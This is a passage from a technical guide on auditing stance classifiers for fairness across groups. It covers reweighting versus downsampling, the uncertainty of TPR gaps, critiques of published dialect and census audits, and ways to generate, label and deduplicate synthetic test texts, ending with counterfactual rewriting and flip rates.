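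Reweighting keeps every text and gives it a weight equal to the share its label should have in the group, divided by the share it actually has. For an even split, "favour" texts in group A get a weight of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and "against" texts get 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. In group B, the weights are 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 and 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The auditor then adds up weights instead of counting texts, so "favour" and "against" have equal totals within each group.

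| Method | Group A, favour and against | Group B, favour and against | Base rates | Standard error of the TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 600 and 400 | 30 and 70 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.086 |
| Downsampling every cell to 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.118 |
| Downsampling only A's favourable cell | 171 and 400 | 30 and 70 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.091 |
| Reweighting | 500 and 500 (weighted) | 50 and 50 (weighted) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.086 |

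Reweighting does not change the TPR. If the classifier recognises 21 of group B's 30 favourable texts, the weighted calculation is (21 × 1.67) / (30 × 1.67), and the weight cancels to leave 0.7. The standard error also stays at 0.084, but software that treats the weighted total of 50 as 50 separate texts would wrongly report 0.065. Copying texts until the cells are equal has the same effect as weighting them and can lead to the same mistake.

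Reweighting gives a more precise estimate of the balanced parity gap than downsampling does. For the equal-error classifier (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2), the standard error is 0.045 after reweighting and 0.073 after downsampling every cell to 30 texts. The weights become a problem when a cell is nearly empty. If only 3 of group B's 100 texts were favourable, each would get a weight of 16.7, and one misclassified text would change the group's balanced share of "favour" labels by 17 points.

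Some auditors downsample many times and average the results. Each random draw discards different texts, so the average TPR approaches the TPR on all the texts in the cell. Reweighting gives that figure in a single calculation, so repeated downsampling is slower, and it doesn't help when a cell has too few texts.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, requires at least 100 records per group, and at least 30 positives and 30 negatives before it computes error rates. Group B would just qualify, but the study warns that error rates for the smallest eligible groups rest on few records. When the same models ran under different numerical settings, the pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where its 95 per cent interval contained the 0.05 threshold, and in none of the 43 cases where the interval excluded it.

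An auditor would need about 230 favourable texts from group B to detect a ten-point TPR gap four times out of five. At a base rate of 0.3, that means finding and labelling about 760 texts from the group. This effort is the main practical reason to consider generated text instead.

### A stance audit on downsampled tweets and posts

Dubreuil and colleagues ran the fullest audit of this kind of stance classifiers, using three existing datasets. They compared dialects on PStance, which contains tweets about Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. SCD contains posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and KE-MLM contains tweets about Trump and Biden. Neither had enough texts in African American English to compare dialects, so they used these two datasets to compare four levels of readability.

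They then downsampled each dataset. For dialect, they cut the 20,575 standard-English tweets to 339 to match the number in African American English. For readability, they kept 262 posts per level from SCD and 160 tweets per level from KE-MLM. They say each group in a sample has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts. This cannot be exactly true for dialect, because 339 is odd, but equal base rates only require the same proportion of favourable texts in both groups. They drew 1,000 samples, used the same ones for all five models, and averaged the results.

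The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. All five came out between 2022 and 2024 and are far weaker than current systems, so the results are little evidence of how a current model would treat these texts. The prompt defined stance, named the target and asked for a single word, "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". It contained no worked examples.

For each target and stance, the equal-opportunity gap was calculated between a group and the remaining texts, and the absolute values of the gaps were averaged.

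| | Mistral | Llama | Falcon | FLAN-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average dialect gap | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average readability gap | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| F1 on PStance | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Neutral answers on PStance | 22% | 61% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The readability results varied by topic. On abortion, the gaps were close to zero. Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to label complex posts as supporting Obama, while Falcon tended to label simple ones that way. GPT-3.5 and Llama labelled complex posts as opposed to gay rights more often than simple ones. All the models were less likely to detect opposition to Biden in very complex tweets, and the gap was widest for FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5. Falcon generally tended to label simple texts as supporting a politician, regardless of party.

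The dialect results were much weaker, and the paper is inconsistent about them. In the abstract, Dubreuil and colleagues give the association of African American dialect with opposition to Trump as an example of "significant stereotypes". In the results section, they report "very little bias" for dialect and say they found that association only in FLAN-T5, where it was small. FLAN-T5 was also more likely to label standard-English tweets as opposing Biden.

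### How much of the dialect gap could be chance

The 339 dialect tweets cover three politicians and two stances. If they divide evenly, there are about 56 per combination. The standard error of a TPR measured on 56 tweets is 0.05 if the true rate is 0.8 and 0.07 if it is 0.5. The standard-English tweets add almost no sampling error, because the 1,000 samples together use nearly all 20,575 of them.

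If a model treated the two dialects exactly alike, its measured gaps would still scatter around zero with a standard error of about 0.06, and their absolute values would average about 0.05, or 0.8 times the standard error. The average of six such values would vary by about 0.015 from one set of tweets to another, so an average of up to about 0.08 would be unsurprising even without bias.

GPT-3.5's average of 0.04 is therefore what one would expect from an unbiased model. Falcon's 0.07 is within the range of chance, and the figures for Llama and FLAN-T5 are at its edge. Only Mistral's 0.09 is clearly above that range, and not by much. These estimates favour the study, because there would be more noise if the tweets were split unevenly across politicians or if neutral answers were left out, as they appear to be in the F1 scores. Without neutral answers, Llama would have only about 22 usable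 dialect tweets per combination, and an average gap of 0.08 would be typical of an unbiased model.

Agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were tested on the same 339 tweets. If those tweets happened to be unusually hard, the gap could widen for every model at once. The evidence is consistent with a small dialect effect in one or two models, or with no effect at all, and it does not rule out a gap of ten points for a particular politician.

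The 1,000 samples do not solve this problem. Every sample contains the same 339 dialect tweets, so a model's TPR on them is the same each time, and only the standard-English tweets vary. The error bars in the charts show one standard deviation across samples, so they leave out the uncertainty about the dialect tweets. The standard error of a gap in a single balanced sample is about 0.09, because both groups of tweets contribute to the uncertainty, but the spread across samples is only 0.06. Dividing that spread by the square root of 1,000, as one would for independent samples, would give 0.002, which is far too small.

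The readability samples have a milder form of the same fault. SCD has only 310 very complex posts, and each sample uses 262 of them, so each post appears, on average, in 85 per cent of the samples. The results for these posts therefore vary only about 40 per cent as much as they would across new sets of posts.

To include the missing uncertainty, an auditor can use the bootstrap, which draws a new set of 339 tweets from the original 339 with replacement. Some tweets then appear more than once and others not at all, which imitates the chance variation in collecting them. The bootstrap works less well for very small cells, and its intervals are unreliable when samples are extremely small, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).

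Mistral's 40-point gap on simply worded marijuana posts is stronger evidence than the dialect results, but less certain than its size suggests. If each topic kept its share of the dataset after downsampling, each readability level would have about 17 opposed posts on marijuana, and the gap would be almost three times its standard error of about 14 points. However, the readability audit makes 240 comparisons across targets, levels, stances and models, and chance would produce roughly one gap of three standard errors among them. The finding is more credible because GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 show the same pattern, and because complex posts show the reverse.

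Collecting enough real dialect tweets would be expensive. They make up 1.6 per cent of PStance, so getting 230 for each combination of politician and stance would mean labelling about 85,000 tweets.

### Why absolute gaps are too large on average

Dropping the sign of a gap makes noise look like bias. If the true gap is zero, measured gaps of +0.06 and −0.06 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.06. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same problem affects every common way of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap and the average distance from the mean. The proof for the average distance uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average.

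For the variance between groups, they derive the exact size of the error. The measured variance is on average the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. With two groups this means that

average of (measured gap)² = (true gap)² + (standard error of the gap)²

An auditor can therefore subtract the squared standard error from the squared gap and take the square root. A gap of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.06 shrinks to √(0.0081 − 0.0036) = 0.067. For a gap of 0.04 with the same standard error, the subtraction gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues would set to zero.

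Bootstrapping an absolute gap does not correct the error caused by sampling noise and can make it worse. The measured rates already contain noise from the original sample, and each bootstrap draw adds more, which roughly doubles the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people and a classifier whose true performance was 0.8 in every group. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap interval never contained the true between-group variance of zero. Subtracting only the original sampling noise was not enough, but when they also subtracted the noise added by the bootstrap, the interval contained the true value 99.7 per cent of the time.

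The same thing happened with the Adult census data. Ordinary intervals showed a clear difference in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The effect was particularly large for TPR, which is calculated only from people with high incomes. Some groups were also tiny, with American Indian and Eskimo people making up 0.9 per cent of the test set.

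With only two groups, the simplest precaution is to report the gap with its sign, its interval and the number of texts in each cell. The sign can also vary between samples. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) measured gender gaps in predicting occupations, and found a negative TPR gap for surgeons in most samples but a positive one in some small samples. It recommends demographic parity for small datasets because parity uses more records than TPR. But parity is a poor substitute for equal opportunity, for the reasons given earlier.

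### The same models on balanced and natural test sets

Researchers who test language models on tabular data often balance the test set. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of GPT models, gave both groups in its Adult test set the same base rate to isolate the bias caused by the examples in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, examined how much balancing the test set affects the results. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, read census records as text and predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They compared nine prompting methods: one without examples and eight designed to reduce bias through the choice of 16 examples.

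They tested each method on 512 records with equal numbers in all four cells, and on 512 records drawn at random, which kept the natural proportions. They repeated both tests three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average absolute gaps for the nine methods. The last column gives the corresponding averages from the paper's main experiment, which apparently used the whole held-out fifth of the data, about 9,000 records.

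| | Balanced, 512 records | Natural, 512 records | Natural, about 9,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, parity gap | 0.074 | 0.162 | 0.166 |
| Sex, equal-opportunity gap | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| Race, parity gap | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Race, equal-opportunity gap | 0.090 | 0.172 | 0.080 |

Li and colleagues conclude that balanced test sets make models look fairer than they would be in use, and that this helps explain the favourable results of earlier studies. They report that moving to natural proportions raised the parity gap for the eight bias-reduction methods by 138 per cent and the equal-opportunity gap by 50 per cent.

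The rise in the parity gap is close to what the base-rate formula predicts. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 30.4 per cent of men and 10.9 per cent of women in the Adult data have high incomes. The model's TPR exceeded its FPR by about 0.46, so unequal base rates should add about 0.46 × 0.195 = 0.09 to the parity gap. The measured rise was 0.088. For race, the base rates are 25.4 per cent for white people and 15.3 per cent for others, which should add 0.05, and the measured rise was 0.058. The parity gap could therefore double without the model treating anyone differently. Li and colleagues are right that someone who cares about parity in use should not rely on the balanced figure.

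The equal opportunity gap should not change with the base rate, and for sex it barely did. The 50 per cent rise comes entirely from race, where the gap almost doubled. If real, this would be a serious exception to the formulas, but the race figure depends on very few people in the natural sample.

Studies of the Adult data usually divide race into white and non-white (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, 2021). Barach puts the non-white share at 14.5 per cent, so a random sample of 512 would include about 74 non-white people, of whom only about 11 would have high incomes. One extra mistake among those 11 changes the measured TPR by nine percentage points. The balanced sample has 128 non-white people with high incomes. Li and colleagues removed records with missing values, but this barely changes the non-white share: *One-vs.-One Mitigation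 of Intersectional Bias* (2020) counts 6,319 non-white people in the 45,222 complete records, or 14.0 per cent.

At a TPR of 0.7, an unbiased model would show an average absolute gap of about 0.05 in the balanced race sample and 0.12 in the natural one. If the true gap were 0.09, natural samples of this size would give about 0.14 on average. The measured 0.172 could easily differ from that by chance, since it comes from only three random samples, which the nine methods presumably shared. The figure for sex is also stable partly by chance, since a natural sample has only about 19 high-income women and noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.09.

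The larger test set supports this explanation. It has about 190 high-income non-white people and keeps the natural base rates, yet its equal-opportunity gap for race is 0.080, slightly below the balanced figure. If natural base rates had caused the rise to 0.172, the gap should have stayed high. The parity gaps hardly differ between the small and large natural samples. This is also consistent with the explanation, because parity is calculated from all 74 non-white people in the small sample, not just the 11 with high incomes.

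The balanced sample measured equal opportunity more precisely than the natural sample of the same small size. The standard error of its race gap is about 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the natural sample. This advantage depends on having thousands of labelled records from which to fill the rare cell, and an auditor with 30 favourable texts from group B doesn't have them.

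## Generating new texts for each group and stance

An auditor who has only 30 favourable texts from group B can ask a language model to write more. The prompt has to specify the target, the stance and the group. Someone then has to check that the output matches all three, because a correct classification counts as an error if the test text is mislabelled.

### The procedure

These steps combine practices from several studies of stance and toxicity:

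1. Count the real texts in each cell, separately for each target. Three politicians, two groups and two stances make 12 cells.
2. Choose the base rate that every group should have.
3. Calculate how many new texts each cell needs.
4. Prompt the generator for one target, stance and group at a time, and ask for more texts than the quota, because some will fail the checks.
5. Have people or other models label the stance and group of each new text without seeing the prompt that produced it.
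6. Delete refusals, stray remarks by the generator and near-duplicates.
7. Draw each cell's quota at random from the texts that remain, and store every text with a record of where it came from.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the last step. It used eight language models to write 791,283 short monologues about 34 identity groups, as material for hate speech detectors. Each record holds the text, the description of the imagined speaker, the source of that description, the group, the requested sentiment, the generator, every judge's vote and the final label. A stance auditor would add the target, the full prompt and a marker that separates real texts from generated ones. The auditor can then calculate the TPR separately on real and generated texts, or leave out one generator's texts to see whether the result changes.

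### How many texts each cell needs

Suppose a group has n texts, f of them favourable, and the auditor wants a base rate of p. Adding m favourable texts raises the favourable count to f + m and the size of the group to n + m, so m has to satisfy

(f + m) / (n + m) = p

Multiplying out gives f + m = p × n + p × m, and solving for m gives the quota:

m = (p × n − f) / (1 − p)

For group B, which has 30 favourable texts out of 100, a base rate of 0.6 requires (60 − 30) / 0.4 = 75 new favourable texts. The group needs more than 30 because each added text also enlarges it. The number needed rises quickly as p approaches 1, and a base rate of 0.9 would require 600. If the formula gives a negative number, the group already has too many favourable texts, and the auditor needs to add (f − p × n) / p unfavourable ones instead.

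| Goal | New texts for group A | New texts for group B | Generated share of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 0.6 in both | none | 75 favour | 0% and 43% |
| Base rate of 0.5 in both | 200 against | 40 favour | 17% and 29% |
| Base rate of 0.3 in both | 1,000 against | none | 50% and 0% |
| 600 texts in every cell | 200 against | 570 favour, 530 against | 17% and 92% |

Raising group B's base rate to 0.6 takes the fewest texts, but it puts all of them in one group. If the classifier is more accurate on generated text than on real text, group B's TPR rises while group A's stays the same, and a difference between real and generated text looks like a difference between groups. To check for this, the auditor can also generate 75 favourable texts in group A's style, exclude them from the main count, and compare the classifier's results on the two generated batches.

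Bringing every combination of group and stance up to 600 texts requires generating 1,300 new ones. If the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.8, this reduces the standard error of group B's estimated TPR from 0.073 to 0.016, but 570 of group B's 600 favourable texts would then be synthetic.

In a less drastic plan, the auditor first decides how precise the audit must be. Detecting a ten-point TPR gap takes 230 favourable texts, 200 of which the auditor must generate. To keep the base rate at 0.6, the auditor then needs 153 unfavourable texts, 83 of them new.

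When the stance labels include neutral, the auditor chooses a share for each of the three stances, then divides the group's current number of texts with each stance by that stance's share. The largest result is the smallest size the group can have without discarding real texts. Suppose a group has 30 favourable, 60 unfavourable and 10 neutral texts, and the wanted shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Dividing gives 60, 200 and 50, so the group must grow to 200 texts, with 70 new favourable and 30 new neutral ones.

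### Asking for a stance

The simplest prompt states the label and asks for a text to fit it. Wagner, Behrendt and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B in *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection* (2025), for ten questions from X-Stance, a collection of comments by Swiss election candidates on political proposals. Their prompt described a forum user who "is in favor" or "is not in favor" and asked what that person would write. The X-Stance comments they used are in German, so they translated the questions into English and the generated answers back into German. For each question they made sets of 200, 500 and 1,000 comments, half for each stance.

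The generated comments were used to train a stance classifier, not to audit one. Adding 1,000 comments on the matching question raised the classifier's average F1 from 0.693 to 0.723, while adding 1,000 on a different question raised it only to 0.694. The comments therefore contained useful information about the arguments on each issue.

The generated comments did not read much like the real ones. Wagner and colleagues sorted both kinds into quarters by how varied their vocabulary was, and in every quarter the generated comments were on average four to eight times as long as the real ones. They were also more reserved, while some real comments were curt or emotional. A few of the generated texts were not comments at all. One was an offer to help write a message, and another kept repeating a reference to the same European regulation. A current model should make fewer of these mistakes, but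 the prompt would still not specify length or tone. An auditor can match the length of real texts by picking one from the same group at random and asking for about as many words.

The phrase "not in favor" is also too loose for an audit with a neutral label, because it could describe someone who is undecided. A prompt for the "against" cell should state opposition.

In *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025) used GPT-3 to write arguments about 1,643 claims, such as that schools should allow Halloween costumes. A single prompt for each claim requested three supporting and three opposing arguments in the first person. They instructed the model not to state its support or opposition outright. That instruction is worth copying, because a text that opens with "I support this" is a weak test of a classifier. Requesting both sides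 in one prompt should also help to keep their length and style similar.

Neutral texts are harder to request, and Yuan and colleagues made theirs without generating more text. They paired each claim with arguments about other claims on loosely related subjects, such as a claim about student debt with an argument about moral education. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) made irrelevant tweets in a similar way. Three annotators compared 200 of them with 200 natural ones and agreed 91.3 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained to tell the two kinds apart was right only 54.2 per cent of the time. This approach works for off-topic texts, but it doesn't produce texts that discuss rent control at length without taking a side, which are probably the neutral texts that classifiers misclassify most.

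### Adding the group

None of these stance prompts specifies who is writing. An auditor can add the group by describing an imagined author, showing real examples, or naming the group in a sentence template, and each method controls something different.

| Method | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the label | The requested stance | Length, tone and the writer's group |
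| Real examples | Subject, style and length, approximately | Copying, and features that the examples happen to lack |
| Personas | The imagined author's background and outlook | Whether members of the group really write that way |
| Templates with a slot | Every word except the name or group term | The writer's own style, such as dialect |

The best-known collection made from examples is ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues built with GPT-3 (*TOXIGEN*, 2022). It has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements about each group. These equal numbers remove the association between identity terms and toxicity that Dixon and colleagues found in training data.

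For each group, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected between 20 and 50 example sentences of each kind, starting from published text and adding the best of the model's own output. They then showed GPT-3 a handful of examples at a time, and it generated a similar sentence. This method controlled the number of texts for each group well, but not their length. Harmless statements averaged 64 characters for women and 112 for Black people. If a classifier does better on longer texts, this difference in length alone will make it seem to treat the two groups differently. GPT-3 also sometimes wrote about a different group from the one in the examples, or about several groups at once.

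ToxiGen's statements are about the groups. To get texts *from* group B, the auditor would put real texts by its members into the prompt, but group B has only 30 favourable texts. If the prompt always contains the same five, the output will keep repeating their arguments and phrasing, so the auditor should draw a new sample for every request. Even then, 75 new texts modelled on those 30 can't add kinds of support that the 30 lack. The auditor also needs to keep some real texts out of the prompts to compare with the output, since a generated text's resemblance to its own examples is weak evidence that the generator imitates the group well.

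Personas are short descriptions of an imagined author. Zhang and colleagues began with 457,000, some inferred from extremist forum posts and others taken from a general collection, and selected 2,285 that differed as much as possible. They measured variety with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The average distance between two GPT-4o-mini outputs rose from 0.42 without personas to 0.58 with them. More distant personas also tended to produce more distant texts, with a correlation of 0.61.

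More variety overall does not guarantee the right variety within a group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models given a persona reproduced its opinions accurately but too uniformly, hiding the differences among people in the same demographic group. In an audit, texts this uniform would make a classifier's result on group B look more certain than it is, because the classifier would tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. A persona also describes a person rather than a way of writing. If the sensitive group is a dialect, describing a young man from Atlanta does not specify how he would write, so real examples of the dialect are the better choice.

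The methods can be combined. For example, a prompt might state the stance, give a persona that varies between requests, and include a few real tweets in the dialect. Another approach is to rewrite a real text in the other group's language, which preserves more of the original argument.

### Templates with a slot

Templates give the tightest control, and a language model can now write thousands of varied sentences where researchers once wrote a few dozen.

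In *Pro-Woman, Anti-Man?*, Li and Zhang (2024) tested stance classifiers for gender bias with GenderStance, a set of about 36,000 samples that includes sentences with male nouns and sentences with female nouns. All the models were biased and tended to label sentences with male nouns "against" and those with female nouns "favour". Li and Zhang traced the bias both to the stance data used for fine-tuning and to the pretrained models themselves. Their audit compares texts by the group they mention, and a bias of this kind would show up as a parity gap on a balanced set.

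Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran a far larger test of this type in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, with a placeholder X for a politician, country or company. For each sentence, they gave GPT-5.1 five randomly chosen keywords to include and a label to imply without stating it. Every label got the same number of sentences. They then inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies, and varied the language and the prompt, which produced 1.9 billion results from 16 open models released between 2023 and 2025.

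To calculate a name's bias score on a stance task, they first score the model's output for each sentence, counting "favour" as 2 and "against" as 1. A model that gives "favour" a probability of 70 per cent scores 1.7. From this they subtract the mean score for all other names in the same sentence, then divide by the standard deviation of those names' scores. If the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation 0.05, the result is +2. The name's bias score is the average of these results over all sentences.

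Across the political tasks, left-wing and centrist politicians averaged +0.040 and right-wing and far-right ones −0.052. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019, the same direction as in Li and Zhang's results. These numbers are scores divided by the standard deviation, not TPR gaps. The division removes the original scale, so a name can have a high score even if it changes the probability of "favour" by only a few points.

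Elbouanani and colleagues also checked whether generated sentences give the same results as real ones, which few studies of synthetic audits do. For stance, they took 593 tweets from P-Stance, the collection that Dubreuil and colleagues used for their dialect audit, and replaced the politician's name with X. They generated a matching synthetic set, scored every politician on both sets, and correlated the scores. In English, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 across seven models. Across all 21 combinations of model and language, only Mistral-7B in Chinese fell below 0.84, at 0.59. Agreement was less consistent for fact-checking, where the lowest correlation was 0.57.

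This is good evidence that generated sentences can show which politicians a model favours. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because the correlation would be the same if every synthetic score were half the real one. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the real tweets that contained clues such as gender or a specific policy. Some generated sentences still contain clues. One synthetic P-Stance sentence has "real Democrats" celebrating the movement behind X, which fits Bernie Sanders but not Donald Trump. If a model is less confident about that sentence when it names Trump, the mismatch may be the cause rather than any bias about the name.

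The comparison is weak evidence either way for an audit by dialect or by the author's gender, because swapping a name changes the target of the text, while these audits keep the target and change how the whole text is written.

### Near-duplicates

A model that answers the same prompt hundreds of times tends to repeat itself, and repeated texts add less information than independent ones. Suppose the 75 new texts for group B are 15 arguments, each in five slightly different wordings, and the classifier gives all five wordings the same label. The 75 texts then carry only as much information as 15 independent texts. At a TPR of 0.8, the standard error on the generated batch is 0.10, but a program that treats all 75 texts as independent would report 0.05.

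The usual way to remove near-duplicates is to compare embeddings and drop any text too similar to one already kept. Zhang and colleagues did this with the personas they had inferred from forum posts. Their limit was a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and it removed 15.7 per cent of the personas. For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen's team used a stricter limit of 0.7 to keep test statements distinct from training statements.

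Neither figure applies directly to stance. "Rent control protects tenants" and "Rent control harms tenants" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings, so texts should be compared only within a cell. The comparison should include the real texts used as examples, because a generator can copy them with a word or two changed. The right threshold depends on the embedding model, and the auditor can set it by reading pairs of texts at several levels of similarity.

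### Who decides that a text is favourable

A label taken from the prompt records what the auditor asked for, which may differ from what the generator wrote. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate statements that GPT-3 produced from 125 prompts, 62 meant to give toxic statements and 63 meant to give harmless ones. The raters agreed with the intended label for 95.2 per cent of the harmless statements but only 67.7 per cent of the toxic ones. They therefore judged only about a third of the statements toxic, although about half were meant to be.

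A similar failure would distort both the base rate and the measured TPR in a stance audit. Suppose one in ten of the 75 "favour" texts generated for group B actually opposes the politician. The true base rate is then 0.56 instead of 0.6. The equal-error classifier (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) has a measured TPR of 0.74 on the generated batch and 0.76 on the whole cell. An auditor would report a four-point gap between groups that the classifier treats identically. In general, a share e of reversed labels lowers the measured TPR of a batch by e × (TPR − FPR), so better classifiers show a larger drop.

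Three raters checked 200 of the arguments that Yuan and colleagues generated, and by majority vote 99 per cent followed the instructions. The only fault in the rest was that they were not written in the first person. The raters agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they were checking whether the model had written three supporting and three opposing arguments in the right order, which is easier than judging an author's stance from a single text alone.

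Real opinions are much harder to label. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements from group deliberations as opposing, neutral or supporting. All four agreed on only 15 statements, and kappa was 0.40. The sample is small, and three labels leave more room for disagreement than two, but the large gap between 0.40 and 0.95 suggests that generated arguments are more clear-cut than real statements and easier to check.

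To make the labels comparable, the auditor should mix the real and generated texts together and have the same annotators label them all without seeing the prompts. The annotators also need written rules for unclear cases, such as whether praise for Bernie Sanders counts as opposition to Joe Biden when both are candidates. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying a vague rule increased agreement among people and between people and models.

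Language models can do much of this labelling. Nakamura and co-authors labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, working independently of one another, and 13 models labelled the same texts using the same rules. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In *Beyond Polarization*, the model matched the consensus of three students at least as well as a held-out fourth student did in 150 of 160 comparisons.

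The model that judges the generated texts should not be the one that wrote them, because it might accept its own mistakes. Preferably, it should not be the audited model either. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026), one model wrote restaurant reviews with intended labels for each aspect of the meal, and a different model, trained on real reviews, checked whether 1,800 of them matched those labels. Reviews matched their labels more often when the generation process included verification steps than when it used plain prompting.

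Zhang and colleagues labelled texts with a panel of four general language models and two moderation tools, and counted a text as hateful if at least four of the six classified it that way. The panel matched the majority of three human annotators on 87 per cent of 400 texts, with a kappa of 0.73, while pairs of annotators reached only 0.41. A majority of three is steadier than any single annotator and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa does not show that the panel labels texts better than a person. All four language models on the panel had also generated some of the texts.

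The auditor also needs to check separately that each generated text fits its group label. For dialect, the auditor can run the generated texts through the same classifier that sorted the real ones and discard those it assigns to another variety. This makes the two sets comparable in how they were labelled, but it favours texts with many obvious dialect features. Readers who speak the dialect are more likely to notice when a text overuses these features.

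### Losing the ambiguous texts

If the auditor checks the labels and keeps only the texts that all readers agree on, the test becomes easier, because classifiers often misclassify the texts that readers disagree about.

In the study by Zhang and co-authors, human annotators were unanimous on 281 of the 400 texts, and the panel gave the same label to 276 of these, or 98.2 per cent. On the other 119, the panel matched the human majority only about 60 per cent of the time. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that models disagreed most on the political texts that also divided people.

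A strict voting rule can discard many usable texts. When Zhang and colleagues tested their panel on HateXplain, a set of real posts with human labels, requiring four votes out of six caught 91.8 per cent of the hateful posts, while requiring all six caught only 30.7 per cent. Ambiguity cannot explain the whole drop. The six judges individually missed between 2 and 24 per cent of the hateful posts, and these misses add up to 51 per cent, so at least 49 per cent should have passed a unanimous vote even if no two judges missed the same post. The rest of the drop may come from answers that the program could not parse as yes or no and recorded as abstentions. Even a 49 per cent pass rate would lose about half of the hateful posts, although the researchers had already excluded posts labelled merely offensive, the most obvious borderline cases.

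In the earlier example of 20 plain and 10 ironic tweets from group B, the classifier recognised 90 per cent of the plain tweets and 60 per cent of the ironic ones, giving a TPR of 0.80. If the generator produces the same mixture, but the label check keeps 95 per cent of the plain texts and only 30 per cent of the ironic ones, plain texts make up 86 per cent of the generated batch and the TPR on it is 0.86. With 75 such texts and the 30 real ones, group B's measured TPR is 0.84. If group A's cell holds only real texts with the original mixture, the classifier seems to favour group B by four points, which would hide a real disadvantage of the same size.

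Most generators probably do not produce the same mixture of clear and ambiguous opinions as real texts contain. A prompt that asks for a supporter's opinion will mostly yield plain support, and seldom half-ironic or grudging support. In the data of Wagner and colleagues, the generated comments formed two well-separated clusters, one for each stance, and some real comments lay between them. Part of this separation arose because their classifier had already learned to distinguish the stances. Still, they used the gap to find ambiguous real comments that were worth labelling by hand, and training on these as well as the generated comments improved the classifier further.

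Keeping a text whenever most judges agree on its label discards fewer texts than requiring unanimity, but it needs a rule for ties. Zhang's panel counts a text as not hateful if only three of the six judges call it hateful. The equivalent rule for stance would put every tied text in the "against" cell, where a reasonable "favour" label from the classifier would count as a false positive. Having people review split votes is safer, and Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement between models in this way.

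Applying the strict filter to the real texts as well would make the two sets comparable, but if annotators were unanimous as rarely as in *Beyond Polarization*, only about 11 of group B's 30 favourable texts would remain. It is better to set quotas within the cell. If annotators disagree on a third of the real favourable texts, 25 of the 75 generated ones should also be disputed. The auditor may have to prompt for these specifically, asking for sarcasm, mixed feelings or implied support. Reporting the TPR separately for unanimous and disputed texts then shows whether a gap between the groups comes from how the classifier handles plain statements or difficult cases.

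## Rewriting real texts in another group's language

An auditor can avoid quotas by rewriting existing texts. Each of group A's texts is rewritten with group B's markers, such as its dialect, while keeping the stance. If group A has 600 favourable and 400 unfavourable texts, the originals and the rewrites both have a base rate of 0.6. The two sets also contain nearly the same arguments about the same subjects, unlike sets generated separately.

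The method resembles matched-guise experiments in sociolinguistics, in which people rate speakers they hear in different dialects or languages. If the message is the same, a difference in the ratings should come from the way of speaking. Here a classifier replaces the listeners, and the pairs of original and rewritten texts test counterfactual fairness, the requirement that the label not depend on the group marker.

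### Flips and averages

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different labels. Suppose an auditor rewrites 100 favourable texts in group B's dialect and gets these results:

| Label on the original | Label on the rewritten text | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Favour | Favour | 70 |
| Favour | Against | 10 |
| Against | Favour | 10 |
| Against | Against | 10 |

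The classifier recognises 80 of the originals and 80 of the rewritten texts, so the TPR gap is zero. Yet its label changed in 20 pairs. If b pairs lose the "favour" label through rewriting and c pairs gain it, out of n pairs,

TPR gap = (b − c) / n

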